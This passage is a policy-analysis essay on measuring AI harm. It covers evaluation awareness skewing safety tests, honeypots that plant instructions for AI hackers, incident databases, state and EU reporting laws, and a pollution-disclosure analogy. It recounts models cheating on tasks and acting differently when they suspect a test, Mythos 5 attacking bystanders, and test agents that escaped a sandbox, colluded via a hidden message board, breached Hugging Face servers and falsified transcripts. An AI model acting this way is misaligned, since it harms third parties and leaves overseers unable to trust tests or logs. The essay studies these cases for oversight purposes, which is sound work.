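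Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so in 96 percent of tests and 96 percent of real tasks, it cannot tell them apart, and its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. If it suspects a test in only 5 percent of real tasks, the tests mostly show how it acts when it has a suspicion that is rare in use.

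In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects one in 96 percent of 10,000 runs, and none of the runs shows a failure. Only the other 400 runs would then provide evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit on its failure rate in that state would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 75 in 10,000. The worst case is surely too pessimistic, since models often misbehave while reasoning that they may be in a test. But a developer who wants to use a lower figure needs to measure how much the suspicion changes behaviour.

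In Anthropic's audits, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. A score that high is supposed to mean that awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. Anthropic's latest system card drew criticism from cheema, whose main complaint is that the company offers little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

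One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task fell from 34 to 7 percent when the author added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the added sentence is a much more explicit clue than most tests contain.

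A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in use. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario and found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. Its reasons were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

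Newer models behaved better in the replayed scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Either explanation fits the good test result, but the two imply quite different behaviour outside the test.

### Recognizing a test and cheating on it

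Volkswagen's engineers made its cars recognize tests in order to deceive regulators, but a model can recognize a test without deceiving anyone. It may have learned to recognize tests from the many descriptions of them in its training data, and it may openly say when it suspects one. Anthropic's published principles allow Claude to point out a possible test, as long as it behaves as though the consequences may be real.

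Showing that a model deceived its testers requires evidence that it changed its behaviour because of the test and that it did so to mislead them. The experiment with Fable 5.2 provides some evidence of a change but hardly any of a motive. The model may have been hiding a tendency to cheat, or it may have taken the added sentence as a hint that its user cared about honest work. Intent matters for deciding how far to trust a model, but if the model cheats more when nobody mentions a benchmark, the test underestimates the hazard in either case.

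The nearest equivalent of Europe's road tests for cars would be scenarios built from tasks that people have given to AI agents and agreed to share, though these are harder to standardize and score. An easier check is to run each scenario twice, once unchanged and once with an added clue that it is a test, and publish both failure rates. A large difference would give regulators reason not to take the lower rate at face value, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the added clue may have little effect on a model that already behaves as if it is being tested.

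## Can AI harm be monitored in the world?

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers thought to try. An air monitor, by contrast, detects lead even if nobody predicted where it would come from. The equivalent for AI would measure harm where it happens, whichever model caused it, and would be run by someone who doesn't work for the developer.

Researchers have built something like a monitor for one kind of AI harm, hacking. In 2024 Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet to attract hackers. They hid instructions in the servers' replies that a language model would tend to obey and an ordinary hacking script would ignore. In three months they recorded more than 8 million attempted break-ins and identified eight probable AI agents. They could measure attackers without their agreement, and they knew how many attacks they had examined, so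 they could calculate a rate of about one in a million. But the method detects only hacking, and a count from 2024 is far too old to describe attacks in 2026.

For most other harms, people count events that somebody noticed and wrote down. Such a count depends on more than how dangerous AI is:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

If people use AI twice as much and the share of harmful events recorded rises from 10 to 15 percent, the number of recorded events triples, even though AI is no more dangerous per use. An analyst needs separate figures for use and for the share of events recorded to determine whether a higher count reflects greater danger, and most existing records include neither.

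### Incident databases

The best-known public list of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news story, and editors add it if it describes actual or narrowly avoided harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. Stanford's annual AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. If AI use doubled over the same period, recorded incidents per use fell by 22 percent.

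The entries also vary greatly in scale, from a single bad answer from a chatbot to a fraud with thousands of victims. The database misses anything that stays inside a company and other harms that no journalist heard about, such as bad medical advice that the patient never traced to a chatbot. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compiles its own list with software that searches news from around the world for AI incidents, which reduces the dependence on volunteers but not on journalists. Both lists are good for discovering new kinds of harm but poor for judging whether a known kind is becoming more common.

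Escapes from test environments show how quickly a count can rise when people start looking. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures. By November, the Governor of California was citing "dozens of recent incidents". The public learned of some of those events late. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but Reuters did not uncover it until September. Models may well have been escaping more often too, but we cannot tell from the public count how much more often.

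### Fraud records and companies' own data

Fraud has better records because victims lose money and complain. The FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. About 22,000 of them mentioned AI, with losses of around $893 million, or 4 percent of all losses. That share depends on victims noticing that AI was used. Someone who hears a cloned voice may work out later that it was fake, but someone who receives a well-written letter can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

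Surveys can detect fraud that nobody reported. For the official crime survey of England and Wales, a random sample of residents are asked whether they have been victims. The resulting estimate is about 4 million frauds a year, fewer than one in seven of which reach the authorities. The survey's denominator is the adult population, and changes in people's willingness to complain have little effect on the results. It is probably the closest thing to an ambient monitor for any common AI harm. Like other ambient monitors, it measures all sources together, so a rise in fraud could be due to AI, a new payment system or a recession.

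AI developers have usage figures that everyone else lacks. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because this is a rate, readers can compare it with later rates even if the number of users changes. But it depends on the company's method for detecting such conversations, and a new method could suddenly change the rate. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed or helped, since many would have been in distress anyway.

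Usage data miss models that people run on their own computers, and they usually miss what happens after a conversation ends. The company also decides which rates to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether it has withheld others.

### What developers must report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois use an identical definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. It covers four kinds of event:

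- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that results in death or injury
- a catastrophe, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition, and its Code of Practice fills in the procedure for companies that sign it.

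| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Yes, with details in a voluntary code |
| What counts | The four kinds of event above | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
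| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether internal use was involved | The same | Timeline, harm, chain of events, root cause and corrective action |
| Publication | Anonymized yearly summary | Yearly report on AI safety risks from a new state office | No general duty to publish the reports |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU's procedure requires companies to follow their first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies must also look for incidents themselves, for example in media reports and public databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. This is an advantage over the state laws, under which a company could comply for years while submitting only a few sentences.

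According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. This makes it less strict than it looks beside California's. A company that is slow to reach that conclusion gets more time, and none of these deadlines makes a company notice an incident sooner.

There are no results to compare yet. California's emergency office will publish its first summary in 2027, and Johnson (2025) reports that the summary won't identify the models involved. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that the public can't request the original reports either, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. The office can share the reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government.

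A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing went wrong, that what went wrong wasn't serious enough to report, or that companies weren't reporting. The harm thresholds work like a very high detection limit. An instrument that registered lead only after 50 people had died would miss it in most contaminated places. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

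### The Toxics Release Inventory

The closest precedent in pollution control is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. A US plant in a covered industry must report every year how much of each listed chemical it released to air, water and land. The requirement applies if the plant has at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Most of these releases are legal and routine. EPA publishes each plant's figures under the plant's name.

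Congress did not require plants to install new instruments. A plant with monitoring data must use them, but many plants estimate their releases, either by multiplying production by a standard factor or by subtraction:

release = amount bought − amount in products − amount sent away as waste

When a factory estimates its releases by subtracting one large quantity from another, a small error in either can cause a large percentage error in the result. Suppose a factory buys 100,000 pounds of solvent and records 88,000 pounds as sold in its products and 7,000 as sent away as waste. It reports the remaining 5,000 pounds as released. If the products contain 2 percent less solvent than recorded, the true release is 6,760 pounds, 35 percent more than reported.

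The first figures came out in 1989 and embarrassed many companies. James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the firms whose share prices fell most then cut their reported releases more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

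Part of that decline was real, but disclosure didn't cause all of it, because Congress also tightened the air pollution laws in 1990. Another part came from the reporting threshold. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use by 6 percent, to about 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report. The record then shows a drop of 2,000 pounds, although the plant still releases nearly 1,900. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that thresholds may account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

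Changes in coverage can also raise the reported figures without a matching rise in pollution. The national total more than doubled when mines and power plants began reporting for 1998. Analysts therefore tracked a fixed set of industries and chemicals over time, which was possible because each record identified the plant and the chemical. An anonymized summary of AI incidents would lack comparable identifying details.

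In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton checked the reports against EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies reported. They also looked at the first digits of the figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and only 5 percent with 9. The monitor readings roughly followed this pattern, but companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some plants were reporting inaccurately. They could make the first comparison only because the air monitors existed, and nobody could check an AI developer's annual count that way.

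The inventory probably worked largely because investors and neighbours knew which company to blame. California's summaries won't include that information. However, a chemical plant knows what solvent it has bought, while an AI developer that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report. Publishing names could give developers more reason not to look.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that the company never meant to release.

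Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for distributing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

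Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself when its security software, which uses AI to sort through warning signs, picked up a pattern of suspicious activity. Staff closed the security gaps, told law enforcement and publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose model they were using. Much like an ambient pollution reading, the company's finding established the damage without identifying the source.

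OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19. The next day its staff found stolen Hugging Face login details and contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Each company had only part of the evidence, so attribution depended on the source opening its records. With CFC-11, scientists could narrow down the source from air measurements alone.

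OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. The access was unusually good, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its own response from the inquiry. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. An investigator who relies on a model's logs therefore needs some way to check them, much as Chinese regulators needed satellites.

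### What would have registered it beforehand?

Training compute would not have singled out the research model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, traits that a count of operations does not measure. A capability test could have shown that the models were able to carry out such an attack, and OpenAI was running such a test at the time. Public databases, fraud records and customer usage data would have shown nothing, because the agents were working inside the company.

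The reporting laws would not have helped either, since even after the attack, California read its own law as not covering it. Arnold and Llerena think it could be argued that the attack fell under the deception clause, but that it would be hard to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They object that officials often can't judge deception or risk without the information a report is supposed to provide.

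OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem several times. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the hacking test but decided not to stop the test. On July 5, after the software service crashed, they found that someone had taken control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and restarted the tests two days later. The managers responsible for security incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

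If the law had required reports of near misses like these, California's 15-day deadline would have made a report on the events of May 26 due by June 10, four weeks before the agents began the activity that led to the attack. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report on the alert would have been due on June 30, provided OpenAI had recognized the alert as reportable, which is doubtful given how its staff treated it.

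An early report might still have changed nothing, because a state office would have received a short description of agents leaving notes in a software service, and few officials would have seen a reason to intervene. The report would more plausibly have helped by making OpenAI's managers read and sign an account of what their staff had found.

### What outside measurers would need

Investigators most need access to unreleased models, since the main attacker in this case was one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. The search would show whether an incident was isolated or one of many. The possibility that there were many is worth checking because OpenAI's own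 inquiry found signs that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

California has begun to build institutions for monitoring AI harm. Two new laws set up a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems (SB 813) and create a state registry of AI auditors (AB 1405). Neither guarantees that an auditor will see the information METR saw. The Governor's November recommendations would also expand incident reporting.

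Companies would need a shared definition of what counts as one event. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident, as 700 misbehaving agents or as 41 compromised servers. Without a shared definition, two companies with identical problems could report totals that differ by a factor of hundreds. The definition should also cover failed attempts, because an agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment has shown the same tendency as one that succeeds.

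Developers would also need to report how much their models are used, including internally. Ten escapes is a rate of one in a million if there were 10 million agent runs, but one in 10,000 if there were only 100,000. Because a run can last a minute or several days, hours of agent activity may be a better denominator than the number of runs. Companies could easily report both, because they already track their computing bills.

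Reports of near misses are the hardest to collect, because the people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. Aviation has the best-known solution. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of such errors, removed the names and shared the lessons. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

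Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for AI, with laws that let companies anonymize and combine some reports so that they aren't punished for finding problems. This conflicts with the Toxics Release Inventory's approach of naming every plant. Regulators could compromise by publishing company names for actual harm and keeping them confidential for near misses, but companies would then have a reason to classify borderline cases as near misses. Regulators would also have to avoid penalizing developers for reporting many near misses. The developer that reports the most may be the one that looks hardest, and a penalty would lead it to report fewer near misses without making its models safer.
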